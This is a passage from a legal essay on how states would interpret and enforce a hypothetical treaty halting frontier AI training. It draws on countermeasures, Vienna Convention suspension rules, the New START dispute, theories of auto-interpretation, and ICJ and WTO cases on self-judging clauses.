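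The response must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. Hungary had broken the 1977 treaty by refusing to finish its part of the dam project, so Czechoslovakia had a breach to respond to. But when Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube, it took control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. The Court held that this was disproportionate and therefore unlawful. Hungary had also accused Czechoslovakia of breach and gone too far in response.

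A countermeasure is supposed to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it. The state taking it must therefore end it once the other state complies and should, as far as possible, choose a measure it can reverse. Even as a countermeasure, a state may not use force, violate fundamental human rights, or interfere with the inviolability of diplomats and their archives, and it must still follow any dispute settlement procedure that applies.

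A government that resumed AI training would struggle to meet these conditions. It could stop the training run and delete the resulting model, but its researchers would still know what they had learned. A countermeasure also excuses a breach only towards the state that broke the treaty first. In a halt treaty with twenty parties, a government that resumed training because of one violator would also break its promise to the other eighteen. Withholding inspection access or data from the violator would be easier to limit and to undo.

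A state's response need not concern the same subject as the breach. If the other government let AI training continue, the state could suspend an unrelated obligation towards it, although suspending a closely related one is more likely to count as proportionate. A state does not need a breach to justify an unfriendly but lawful act, which lawyers call retorsion. Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, explains that a sanction counts as retorsion as long as it breaks no obligation owed to its target. A government with no treaty duty to sell advanced chips to a rival could therefore stop selling them, even if the rival had broken no obligation.

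Hofer also concludes that customary law does not yet allow a state to take countermeasures over a breach that has not directly injured it, because governments seldom claim such a right in legal terms and many others object to unilateral sanctions. Western governments considered such countermeasures when they discussed confiscating Russian state assets for Ukraine. The Commission left open whether states may take them.

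Countermeasures also favour strong states. Members of the Commission from developing countries feared that countermeasures would let powerful states put pressure on weaker ones, and that weaker states would have little chance of doing the same, according to the notes to the casebook version of the Arbitral Tribunal's award. A country with no AI industry and little trade to withhold could do almost nothing about a breach by the United States or China.

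### Suspending the treaty itself

A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force and only temporarily excuses the state taking it from performing its obligation. The law of treaties separately allows a state to suspend or end the obligation itself, but under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention it may do so only after a material breach. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A late report would rarely qualify, but letting a banned training run continue almost certainly would.

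If a treaty has two parties, the injured state can invoke a material breach to suspend or end it. If it has more, Article 60(2) offers several options. The other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among everyone. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Neither of these options fits a halt very well, because unanimity is hard to reach and a government cannot resume training with respect to the violator alone.

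Article 60(2)(c) covers treaties under which a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" as regards further performance. Any party except the violator may then suspend the treaty between itself and all the other parties. The International Law Commission, which drafted the provision in the 1960s, had disarmament treaties in mind. If one country secretly keeps its weapons, the others are in danger because they gave up theirs. A treaty to halt frontier AI would very probably qualify, since a government that stops its developers risks falling behind anyone who cheats. The Commission applied the same idea in Article 42 of its 2001 articles, under which a breach of such a treaty injures every other party. Each of them could then take countermeasures without relying on the disputed right that Hofer examines.

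This protects honest parties, but it also makes the treaty fragile. Suppose twenty countries have agreed to halt and one concludes that another has cheated. It suspends the treaty and lets its own developers resume. The other eighteen may not believe the accusation, but they now face at least one country that is openly training. Each has to decide whether to follow, so one country's misreading of the evidence could end the halt everywhere.

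The Vienna Convention slows this down a little. Under Article 65, a party that wants to suspend the treaty must tell the others what it proposes to do and why, and normally give them at least three months to object. If any party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. After twelve months without one, a party can start a conciliation procedure under Article 66, but the conciliators can only make recommendations. The three-month period does not apply in cases of special urgency, an exception a government would surely invoke if it thought a rival was about to complete a dangerous system.

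The United States has never ratified the Convention, so the exact procedure does not bind it as a treaty. In the Danube case the Court said that the procedural articles at least generally reflect customary law and rest on a duty to act in good faith. Hungary had given only six days' notice. If anyone had the power to judge the matter, a government that gave no notice would have trouble defending itself.

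It is not fully clear how the two routes fit together. In 1978 France argued that any breach on its part was not material, while the United States argued that the breach was material, pointing to Pan Am's losses. The arbitrators did not decide the point and relied on countermeasures instead. A minor breach can therefore justify a countermeasure even though it could never justify suspending the treaty. After a serious breach, a government can probably choose either to keep the halt in place and withhold something else, or to free itself from the halt.

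### New START, 2023 to 2026

The United States had to make this choice over New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and provided for inspections and data exchanges. In August 2022 Russia refused an American inspection. *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* recounts that the State Department reported to Congress on Russia's compliance in January 2023, and that President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia would suspend its participation. Russia also complained, among other things, that it could not verify how the United States had converted some launchers and bombers that no longer counted under the limits.

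The United States rejected the suspension as "legally invalid", so in its view Russia remained bound and was now in breach. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes the US response, which came in two steps. After confirming that Russia would not send its twice-yearly data on 30 March, the United States withheld its own. From 1 June it also stopped sending notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, and stopped providing telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. It kept to the treaty's central limits on weapons and continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under two older agreements.

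The American fact sheet follows the legal conditions closely. The State Department said it was responding to Russian violations, had notified Russia beforehand, and would reverse the measures if Russia came back into compliance. The measures were easy to defend as proportionate, since each matched something Russia had stopped doing or allowing. Some of them had little effect on Russia, which had not notified the United States of any plan to send inspectors since February 2020. The United States may not have needed a legal excuse for withholding telemetry, because the treaty required it only for an agreed number of launches, and Russia's refusal to meet had kept the two countries from agreeing on a number.

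The measure was harder to reverse than the fact sheet suggests. The United States could resume notifying Russia at any time, but learning months late that a missile had moved would be of little use to Russia. The Commission uses almost this example in its commentary, where it points out that a duty to notify others of an activity has no value once the activity is over. It asks for reversibility only "as far as possible", so the lost information probably did not make the measure unlawful.

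According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*, a State Department official said that the two sides had talked in the last week of May and that Moscow "refused to change their current course". But Russia did not escalate very far. It said that it would keep to the treaty's central limits despite the suspension, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, and Reuters noted in June that Putin had not formally withdrawn from the treaty. The earlier INF Treaty dispute, by contrast, had ended with the United States leaving the agreement.

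The United States could have argued that Russia's conduct was a material breach and suspended the whole treaty. It used countermeasures instead, which kept the limits on both arsenals, at least on paper, while each government had less information to check the other's compliance. A halt treaty could similarly continue for a while, with both sides promising not to train AI models but refusing to let each other check.

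No court or arbitrator ruled on whether Russia could suspend New START or whether the American response was lawful. Russia had not returned to inspections or data exchanges when the treaty expired in February 2026, ending both states' obligations under it.

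## Is a state's own reading the law or only a claim about it?

When New START expired, the United States and Russia still disagreed about whether Russia had been free to suspend it. One of them may have been wrong in law, even though nobody had the authority to say so, or there may have been no legal answer without a judge. Legal theorists have defended versions of both views, which have different implications for what a government may claim when a rival reads a treaty differently.

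The invented halt clause gives a way to test them. Suppose everyone agrees a Chinese system has passed the mark. Chinese developers stop their large initial runs but keep refining existing models, because Beijing reads "training" to mean only the initial run. Washington reads it to include refinement. Both governments are sincere, and no tribunal has jurisdiction. Is one of them wrong in law, and what follows if so?

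### A legal order without officials

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought of law as a coercive order, a set of rules that attach sanctions to forbidden conduct. Inside a country, courts and police apply the sanctions. International law has no such officials, so the injured state applies them itself, through reprisals or, before the UN Charter restricted it, through war. Kelsen compared this to societies without courts, where custom lets a victim's family take revenge on the community's behalf. In his view, a state that punishes a breach similarly acts as an organ of the international legal order. He called that order decentralised but still considered it law.

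For this to work, a sanction has to be a response to a wrong. Kammerhofer (2009, *Kelsen*) quotes Kelsen as writing in 1934 that without the principle of just war "there is no international law". But if two states cannot agree and will not arbitrate, each decides for itself whether the other has violated its rights. Kelsen regarded this as a fundamental defect. During the Second World War he proposed a world organisation built around a court with compulsory jurisdiction, whose judgments a council of great powers would enforce.

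Kelsen's theory of interpretation makes the defect more serious. As Berner explains, Kelsen held that a general rule can never settle every detail of its own application. The rule is a frame, and whoever applies it has to choose among the meanings that fit inside. He called the idea of a single correct interpretation a fiction. Scholars can list the possible meanings, but only a body that applies the law can choose one, and its choice makes law for the case.

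The frame does exclude some readings. Hernández notes in *Interpretative Authority and the International Judiciary* that an interpreter cannot adopt a meaning that clearly conflicts with the words of the text, or one that rests on policies wholly absent from it. If Beijing said "training" meant the training of staff, that reading would be outside the frame. But both readings in the example seem to fit, so on Kelsen's theory neither government is wrong until a competent body chooses between them.

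In *What Is Positive International Law?*, Guggenheim (1953) extends this kind of reasoning to facts. He rejects the idea of "facts in themselves" and says that a legal procedure has to establish any fact that matters to the law. On this view, even if every engineer in the world agreed that a system had passed the threshold, that would not be a legal fact until a legal procedure established it.

This is a reasonable description of what courts do, but it leads to a contradiction when the only available organs are the two states in dispute. If Washington established that refining the models is a breach and Beijing established that it is not, both acting as organs of the same legal order, the same work would be lawful and unlawful at once. Each state could also claim to be the one enforcing the law.

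### A right to interpret, without a right to decide

Leo Gross addressed this problem in *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*, an essay in a 1953 volume on Kelsen's theory. *Judicial Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, part of a 1990s debate about who ultimately decides what powers the European Community has, quotes Gross's essay at length.

Like Kelsen, Gross starts from the defect that no authority has general competence to say what the law is, how it applies to a dispute, or what the sanction should be. Without such an authority or an agreement between the states concerned, each state has a right to interpret the law for itself (auto-interpretation). But it has no right to what Gross calls autodecision, a reading that would bind others. A state's interpretation, he writes, "is neither final nor binding upon the other parties".

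Gross argues that because states are legally equal, no party can decide alone what a treaty means. If it could, it could create a rule that binds the other parties without their consent, which would make them its subordinates. The competent organ is therefore all the parties together, whether there are two or twenty, or a tribunal they have set up. Gross keeps Kelsen's idea of an organ, but he doesn't think a single party to a dispute qualifies as one.

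An auto-interpretation binds no other state, and Gross says it is not binding at all. Officials will act on it, but the reading will not excuse them if it turns out to be mistaken.

Gross also assumes, unlike Guggenheim, that a reading can be mistaken before anyone has ruled on it. He writes that we "may never know" which auto-interpretation was correct, and that a controversy may remain unsettled "forever or for a long time". If Washington's reading of "training" is correct, China is in breach from the day it should have stopped refining its models. Nothing happens automatically, because neither government has to accept the other's view. But if the two later agreed to go to court, the judges could find that the breach had begun years earlier, and China might owe reparation for the whole period.

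The Air Services arbitration supports Gross here. French police turned back a Pan Am flight at Orly because France read the treaty as barring the airline from changing aircraft in London. The arbitrators' decision meant that Pan Am had already been entitled to make the change, so France had enforced a reading that was not the law.

In the European debate, the lawyer Theodor Schilling cited Gross to support the claim that each member state must have the final word on which powers it had given the Community. *Judicial Kompetenz-Kompetenz* correctly replies that Gross explicitly denied that auto-interpretation was binding. But it goes too far in the other direction when it describes auto-interpretation as a practical inevitability with little or no normative value, because Gross repeatedly calls it a right in the quoted passages. A state does nothing unlawful by reading a treaty for itself,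 although adopting a reading does not make it correct. The Lake Lanoux arbitrators held that a state need not stop what it is doing merely because another state disagrees.

International courts treat a single party's interpretation much the same way. Zarbiyev writes that they give it no special weight, because it comes from only one party and may be self-serving. In a 1998 ruling on how European customs officers classified computer equipment, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that one party's "subjective and unilaterally determined" expectations could not show the parties' common intention.

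### What the parties can do together

The idea that only the lawmaker can interpret a law with final authority is much older than international law. Berner traces it to the code of the emperor Justinian, which declared the emperor's interpretations beyond question because he alone could make laws. The parties to a treaty make it jointly, so their shared reading is the authentic interpretation. Kelsen, however, used "authentic interpretation" for any interpretation by a body that applies the law, including an ordinary judge. A government that quoted him to show that its own reading was "authentic" would confuse the two meanings.

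For the joint version, lawyers usually cite the 1923 Jaworzina advisory opinion on the Polish-Czechoslovak border. In it, the Permanent Court of International Justice wrote that only those who can "modify or suppress" a legal rule may say with authority what it means.

Zarbiyev is right that the opinion is a weak precedent for treaties, because the Court was not discussing one. The reasoning still applies to treaties fairly easily, since the parties together can amend or end them. But neither China nor the United States can amend the halt treaty alone, so the sentence gives no authority to either state's own reading.

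Some treaties expressly make a joint reading binding. Under Article 1131(2) of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), tribunals hearing investors' claims had to follow interpretations issued by a commission of the three governments. According to Polzin (2019), the commission issued its first binding interpretation in 2001. Zarbiyev adds that the meaning of the same provisions was already in dispute in some pending cases. Investors complained that this was unfair because a government they were suing could help decide what the rules meant during the case.

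Where a treaty has no such clause, it is less certain that a joint reading binds the parties. In the 1960s the International Law Commission wrote that a later agreement on interpretation "must be read into the treaty". In 2018 it concluded that such agreements are not necessarily binding, relying on the wording of Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, which only requires interpreters to take them "into account".

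Zarbiyev criticizes how the Commission reached its position. In its commentary, the Commission did not mention Jaworzina and dismissed the traditional view as "erroneous", although it had held that view only a few years before. Several members objected, including Michael Wood and Roman Kolodkin, former legal advisers to the British and Russian governments. But most states did not engage with the change, some because they lacked the capacity and others for tactical reasons.

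Berner, who wrote two years before the final conclusions, thought that trying to separate binding from non-binding authentic interpretations might prove illusory, because the same parties could rewrite the treaty if they wished. This is persuasive while the parties agree, but the distinction matters once one of them changes its mind. Suppose that China and the United States declared in the treaty's first year that "training" includes refinement, without saying whether the declaration was binding. Three years later, Beijing adopts the narrow reading. If the declaration bound both governments, it settles the question against Beijing. If it did not, it is strong evidence of what the word means, but an interpreter still has to weigh it against everything else, and without a tribunal Beijing does that weighing itself.

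Under the 2018 conclusions, the way parties apply a treaty can also show that they agree on its meaning, provided they have a common understanding that they know about and accept. A party's silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for it to react. If Chinese developers openly refined their models for two years and Washington said nothing, China could argue that its reading had become a shared one. A government that disagrees with a rival's interpretation therefore has good reason to object early and in writing, even if it doesn't expect the rival to change course.

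### Lauterpacht's case for a judge

Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, objected to leaving disputes open in this way because an obligation is hardly an obligation if the party bound by it can decide its content. A borrower who alone decides how much he owes can always decide that he owes nothing. Lauterpacht thought that a legal duty must have content independent of the will of the party it binds, and that this required courts with compulsory jurisdiction.

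Lauterpacht made the argument at length in *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933). He held that every dispute between states has a legal answer if someone has the authority to give it, because a judge who finds no specific rule can still decide from general principles, as national judges do. Governments of the time often said that some disputes were too political for judges or that the law had no answer to them, and he rejected both claims.

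He applied this even to self-defence. A state under attack has to decide for itself, at first, whether it may use force. But if it then says that no court may ever review the decision, it contradicts itself, because it relies on a legal right while refusing any legal test of whether it has one. A government that cited a halt treaty to justify its conduct, and then said that nobody else could examine its reading, would be open to the same criticism.

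Lauterpacht's view of interpretation also leaves little room for one party's word. According to Zarbiyev, he described the common intention of the parties as the primary object of interpretation. On this approach, neither Beijing's nor Washington's private understanding of "training" settles the word's meaning, because the interpreter is looking for what both intended.

In 1925, the Permanent Court had already applied the related principle that nobody can be judge in his own case. The League of Nations Council was to decide whether the Mosul area belonged to Iraq or Turkey, and the Court held that the disputing parties' votes would not count. Guggenheim observes that counting them would have given each side a veto and could have prevented any valid decision. But the Court could exclude those votes only because the Council had other members, and where there is no council or court, excluding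 the parties leaves nobody to decide.

Lauterpacht would therefore say that either Washington or Beijing is wrong about "training", and that a judge could tell them which, so they ought to have one. This seems right as a criticism of any state that claims the last word. It is less effective against Gross, who never gave the debtor control over the debt. In his account the debtor only reads the contract, and may read it wrongly.

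Governments also treat treaties without courts as binding. The United States called Russia's suspension of New START "legally invalid" although no court could hear the matter. About half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample had no dispute resolution provision, and it would be odd to conclude that none of them created real obligations. But in practice, a state whose reading nobody can correct has much of the freedom Lauterpacht wanted to deny it.

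Persuading states to accept a judge would be difficult. *Judicial Kompetenz-Kompetenz* suggests that they are more willing to accept one when a treaty is narrow, because a mistaken judgment then does them less harm. When the Maastricht Treaty extended European cooperation into foreign policy and security, the member states were quick to keep the European Court of Justice out of these fields. A halt treaty might cover a narrow subject, but the stakes would be very high, so its parties would probably hesitate for the same reason.

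### Can argument do part of a judge's work?

Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser under President Kennedy, and Antonia Handler Chayes were less troubled by the lack of courts. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argued that governments mostly intend to keep their treaties. When governments fail to, it is often because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or expertise, or changing what people do at home takes time. Punishment does little to fix these problems. The Chayeses preferred a continuing process in which parties report their actions, answer questions and defend their readings to one another. A state that cannot give an acceptable explanation risks its standing in the organisations it depends on, so it will often change its conduct.

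A government is not free to read a treaty however it likes. In a 1986 article that *Judicial Kompetenz-Kompetenz* cites, the Chayeses criticised the Reagan administration's new reading of a missile defence treaty with the Soviet Union, arguing that one party alone cannot alter a solemn engagement between nations.

Abram Chayes had seen how a government's choice of legal argument can expose it to more or less scrutiny. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States wanted to stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba. It could have claimed self-defence, but it relied instead on a resolution of the Organization of American States, for which it first had to win the votes of other governments. Chayes later explained that such a broad claim of self-defence would have left each nation to decide for itself when to use force, and others could neither have reviewed that decision nor usefully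 criticised it.

In a 1991 article on treaty interpretation, Ian Johnstone explained why such arguments can restrain governments, using the idea of an interpretive community from the literary theorist Stanley Fish. Readers who share training and conventions tend to agree on which interpretations are plausible, even when no rule compels them to. For a treaty, this community includes the officials who negotiated or administer it and a looser circle of lawyers, diplomats and technical experts. A government can still adopt a reading that none of them find plausible, but it will struggle to persuade anyone to accept it.

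This approach gives a useful answer in the test case. AI developers commonly divide their work into pre-training and post-training and call both "training", so many engineers, including Chinese ones, would find Washington's reading natural. Beijing would need contrary evidence, such as records showing that the negotiators had used the word in a narrower sense. Without such evidence, Chinese officials would find meetings with other parties increasingly awkward, and they might eventually agree to stop the refinement or at least limit it.

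But the approach depends on the parties meeting, and on a fair amount of agreement among the people whose opinion counts. Russia's refusal to meet under New START ended much of the exchange that the Chayeses relied on. And if AI engineers disagreed about a word, as they might about whether several models working together are one "system", they could not jointly say which government was wrong.

### The stronger state's reading

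Sceptics reply that argument matters much less than power. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that when states enforce the law for themselves, strong states can easily both violate and enforce it, while the rights of weak states are in danger. Even if a small country has the better reading of a treaty, a large one can act on a worse reading and punish it for objecting. On this account, the stronger party decides what a treaty means in practice.

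George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a related objection to the Chayeses in 1996, arguing that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. As agreements require larger changes, the temptation to cheat grows and enforcement becomes more important. A duty to stop frontier AI development would be among the more demanding ones, so a good record of compliance with easier treaties is little evidence of how well explanation and persuasion would keep states in compliance with it.

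Argument can also favour strong states, because a state needs lawyers to follow a treaty's practice and object in time. Zarbiyev gave limited capacity as one reason some states stayed silent about the International Law Commission's work. A small country might fail to object to a reading because nobody in its foreign ministry was following the treaty's practice.

The sceptics are right that a stronger state's reading can prevail in a dispute, but that does not make it legally correct. A weaker state that gives way under protest has not agreed to that reading. It can object again when the stronger state has a new government, or take the question to a tribunal if one ever gains jurisdiction. These options may help little in a dispute over AI, because a ruling ten years later could not undo what a developer had learned in the meantime.

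Power does not produce a single reading either when the two sides are evenly matched. The sceptic would say that it hardly matters whether Washington or Beijing is wrong in law, only what each can do about it. Washington cannot make Chinese developers stop refining their models, and Beijing cannot make Washington accept that the treaty allows them to continue, so each reading would prevail at home. But a smaller party whose developers depended on American chips would probably come to share Washington's view of what "training" means.

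## Can a treaty make a state's own judgment final?

Gross thought that a state may interpret its treaties for itself but cannot bind others to its interpretation. The parties can change this by agreeing on a self-judging clause. Governments sometimes argue that words such as "which it considers necessary" prevent tribunals from reviewing their decisions. Whether a tribunal agrees depends largely on which part of the clause those words modify.

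### One embargo under two treaties

On 1 May 1985 the United States announced a trade embargo against Nicaragua. Nicaragua challenged it under two treaties, each with an exception for national security.

A 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation between the United States and Nicaragua allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ compared this wording with Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that still contains the basic rules of trade in goods. Article XXI protects action that a state "considers necessary" for the same purpose. Because the 1956 treaty lacked the word "considers", the Court held in paragraph 222 that it could decide for itself whether the American measures qualified.

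The Court required the measures to be necessary, not merely useful, and said in paragraph 282 that necessity was not "purely a question for the subjective judgment of the party". President Reagan's finding on 1 May 1985 that Nicaragua posed an extraordinary threat could not justify earlier US actions, such as mining Nicaraguan ports in early 1984. As for the embargo, the United States had criticised the same Nicaraguan policies for four years, and the Court saw no evidence of how they had become a threat that May. The United States had withdrawn from the case in January 1985, so it was not there to supply such evidence.

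In the GATT complaint, by contrast, the terms of reference did not let the panel examine or judge the validity of the American reliance on Article XXI, or the motive for it (GATT 1986). The panel was uneasy about this and asked what would follow if only the state invoking the exception could interpret it, as the trade news service SUNS (1986) reported. The other members would then have had no obvious way to prevent abuse.

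So the embargo broke one treaty, and nobody decided whether it also broke the other. The comparison is not quite a clean test of the word "considers", because the panel's instructions would have prevented it from deciding even without that word.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further than GATT. A party may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events", related to the treaty's subject matter, have jeopardized its supreme interests. "Decides" comes before the whole condition, whereas "considers" in GATT comes next to "necessary", so Article X seems to let the state judge both whether the events happened and how serious they were. But the withdrawing state must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and describe the events. Other governments can check whether it did so and ask whether the events had anything to do with nuclear weapons,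 although the state might reply that it decides that too.

### Letting the defendant dismiss the case

Some states have used self-judging words to control whether a court may hear a case. Between 1885 and 1909, the Norwegian government and two Norwegian banks borrowed money abroad, including in France. French bondholders later demanded repayment at the value of gold. Norway refused, and in 1955 France sued on the bondholders' behalf.

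In the *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), the ICJ dismissed France's claim against Norway by twelve votes to three because of a reservation that France itself had written. France's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded matters essentially within its national jurisdiction "as understood by" the French government. Norway had made no such reservation, but these declarations work reciprocally, so Norway could invoke France's reservation and say that the loans were a Norwegian matter. Neither government had questioned whether the reservation was valid, so the Court applied it as it stood.

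Hersch Lauterpacht, by then a judge of the Court, agreed that France could not sue, but for a different reason. Lauterpacht (1957), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, argued that the reservation was void and that this made the whole French declaration void too. Under Article 36(6) of its Statute, the Court settles any dispute about its jurisdiction. He wrote that a state may accept very little of that jurisdiction, but it can't accept some and then keep the Court from deciding how much it has accepted.

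Lauterpacht also repeated his older point that a debtor who alone decides what he owes has no real obligation, and cited French and American contract law in support. In 1953 he had told the International Law Commission that the duty to act in good faith might save such clauses from this objection. He now abandoned that view, because good faith is a legal limit only if someone impartial can check it, and the governments that wrote these reservations had deliberately ruled that out. Norway had suggested that the Court could ignore a plainly abusive use of the reservation. Lauterpacht thought that the Court had no such power, and that abuse would rarely be plain anyway, since most disputes concern something a state has done on its own territory and a government can plausibly call almost any of them domestic.

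Lauterpacht held that ordinary treaties without courts can still bind, even though they too lack an impartial judge. Such a treaty fixes what each party has to do, and neither party must accept the other's view of it. Under auto-interpretation, a state judges its own obligations but can be wrong, whereas under a self-judging clause its judgment determines what it owes. Under the invented halt clause, if a Chinese system has passed the mark and China wrongly says it hasn't, China is in breach even though nobody can rule on it. If the clause instead required a party to suspend training when "that Party determines" that a system has passed, China would have no duty to stop until it said so. Lauterpacht would probably have called this a statement of policy and not a legal obligation.

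He considered striking out only the words "as understood by the Government of the French Republic", but such wording was too important to the states that used it. The US Senate had insisted on a similar formula in 1946, and India and South Africa had cancelled earlier declarations to add one.

His colleagues on the Norwegian case disagreed about how the reservation worked. Badawi (1957) considered the reservation conclusive as soon as the defendant invoked it (*Separate Opinion of M. Badawi, Vice-President*). Basdevant had the "most serious doubts" that Norway's own statement was enough to defeat the case (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant*).

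The American version reached the Court two years later. In 1942 the United States had seized nearly all the shares of General Aniline and Film, an American company that it believed the German chemical group I.G. Farben controlled. Switzerland wanted the shares returned to Interhandel, a Swiss company, and said Interhandel had cut its German ties in 1940. The American declaration excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America", and the United States announced that selling the shares was such a matter. Its representative told the judges he assumed they would not look into a state's motives for using the reservation.

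The United States also argued that the seizure was a domestic matter under international law, regardless of its own determination. In *Interhandel Case (Preliminary Objections)* (1959), the ICJ rejected this argument by fourteen votes to one, because whether the shares were enemy property was a question of international law. It declined by ten to five to rule on the objection based on the United States' own determination. It did not need to rule on that objection because it dismissed the case, by nine to six, on the ground that Interhandel's claim was still before the American courts.

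Lauterpacht objected in *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1959) that the Court could not put off deciding whether the reservation was valid. If the United States won at home, it might sell the shares and rely on the reservation again. Spender agreed in *Separate Opinion of Sir Percy Spender* (1959) that, because of the reservation, the United States had not validly accepted the Court's jurisdiction. A majority of the Court has never decided whether such reservations are valid, and a few states, including Mexico and the Philippines, still have them.

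### Giving reasons

Once a court has jurisdiction, it is less willing to treat a government's word as conclusive. In 2004 Djibouti asked France for the file of an investigation into the 1995 death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French judge. A 1986 convention required the two countries to help each other with criminal cases, but Article 2(c) let a state refuse if it considered that helping was likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. France refused, and the dispute led to the ICJ case *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008).

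France argued that the decision was its own to make. The Court accepted that Article 2(c) gave France very wide discretion, but held in paragraph 145 that France still had to use it in good faith. In good-faith review, a tribunal checks that a state's judgment was sincere and plausible but does not substitute its own. According to a summary by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, the French investigating judge refused to send the file because it contained declassified defence documents and witness statements from another case. The Court found that these reasons fell within Article 2(c). It did not ask whether sending the file would have harmed France, and it would not order France to send the file with some pages removed.

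*Declaration of Judge Keith* agreed that the Court could examine the reasons but called this power "very limited". France did lose on another article, which required it to give reasons for any refusal. The Court found that France had given Djibouti none, and added that merely citing Article 2(c) would not have been enough. According to the passage that International Law Observer quotes, a short explanation is more than a courtesy because it lets the refusing state "substantiate its good faith" and may help the other state change its request.

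Lauterpacht said in 1957 that the Court could not review good faith, but in 2008 the Court did review it. The two positions are compatible because the French reservation of 1949 took away the Court's power to decide whether it had jurisdiction, while Article 2(c) only gave France discretion within a treaty, in a case that France had agreed to let the Court hear. A state that wants to prevent good-faith review therefore probably has to deny the tribunal jurisdiction, or at least say expressly that the tribunal may not review good faith.

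A duty to give reasons would be useful in a halt treaty even without a court. If Chinese officials had to explain why they thought a system was below the threshold, other governments could compare the explanation with whatever evidence they had.

### Permits to kill whales

Governments can also keep control by issuing permits. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". Commercial whaling stopped under a moratorium in the 1980s, but Japan went on issuing research permits. From 2005 its programme in the Southern Ocean, JARPA II, aimed to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia sued Japan over the programme in 2010.

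In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, decided in March 2014, the Court held that whether the killing was for purposes of scientific research could not depend only on what Japan believed. Japan could set the numbers and conditions, because the words "thinks fit" applied to those. For the purpose of the killing, the Court applied an objective standard, asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated research aims.

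The judges accepted that JARPA II involved what could broadly be called scientific research, but they were not persuaded that its lethal sampling served the programme's own aims. Japan had given little thought to making more use of non-lethal methods. It killed far fewer whales than it said the research required, with only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks taken over the first seven seasons, yet it did not revise the aims. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers. The Court found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside the research exception, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. Judge Owada, who dissented, would have deferred more to the government issuing the permits.

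Japan ended JARPA II. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about living marine resources from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Soon afterwards it began a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

A halt treaty might well contain a similar exception, allowing governments to license further training for safety research. Under the Court's approach, a tribunal could ask why the research needed such a large model, whether the developer had considered a smaller one, and what researchers had learned from previous runs. It would not have to decide whether the research was good. Without a tribunal, the other parties could ask the same questions, but they would depend on the licensing government for most of the answers.

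### What the trade panel left to Russia

No panel interpreted the words "which it considers necessary" in Article XXI of GATT until 2019. From January 2016, Russia barred road and rail traffic going from Ukraine to Kazakhstan from crossing the Russia-Ukraine border. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers GATT. According to the panel's report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), Russia invoked Article XXI and asked the panel to do no more than record that it had done so.

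The opening sentence of the relevant part of the article protects any action that a member considers necessary for its essential security interests. A list then names three situations, which concern nuclear materials, trade in arms and military supplies, and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Russia said that its own judgment covered both the opening sentence and the list. The panel considered each element separately and asked who should decide it.

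The panel first held that it had the power to determine its own jurisdiction. It then held that whether a state was in one of the three listed situations was an objective question, because there would have been little point in listing them if each state could decide for itself. So the panel itself decided what counted as an emergency in international relations and whether there had been one. It defined an emergency as open or latent armed conflict, or serious tension or instability around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes did not qualify. It found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had been in such a state since 2014, partly on the evidence of UN General Assembly resolutions and other countries' sanctions against Russia. It did not need to say who had caused the emergency. It also checked for itself that Russia had acted during the emergency.

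The panel let Russia define its own essential security interests, as long as it did so in good faith. A member may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. It has to describe the interest clearly enough to show that it is genuine, and the less the emergency resembles war, the more it has to explain. Russia had explained very little, but that was enough because its situation was close to war.

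The panel also reviewed the connection between that interest and the transit ban, but only lightly. In paragraph 7.138 of its report, quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), it set a "minimum requirement of plausibility", meaning that the measures must not be implausible as a way of protecting the interest. Restricting traffic across the border with a country in an armed conflict easily met this requirement. The panel left Russia to decide whether the ban was necessary. It did not ask whether a milder measure would have worked, which a court applying the 1956 treaty might have asked.

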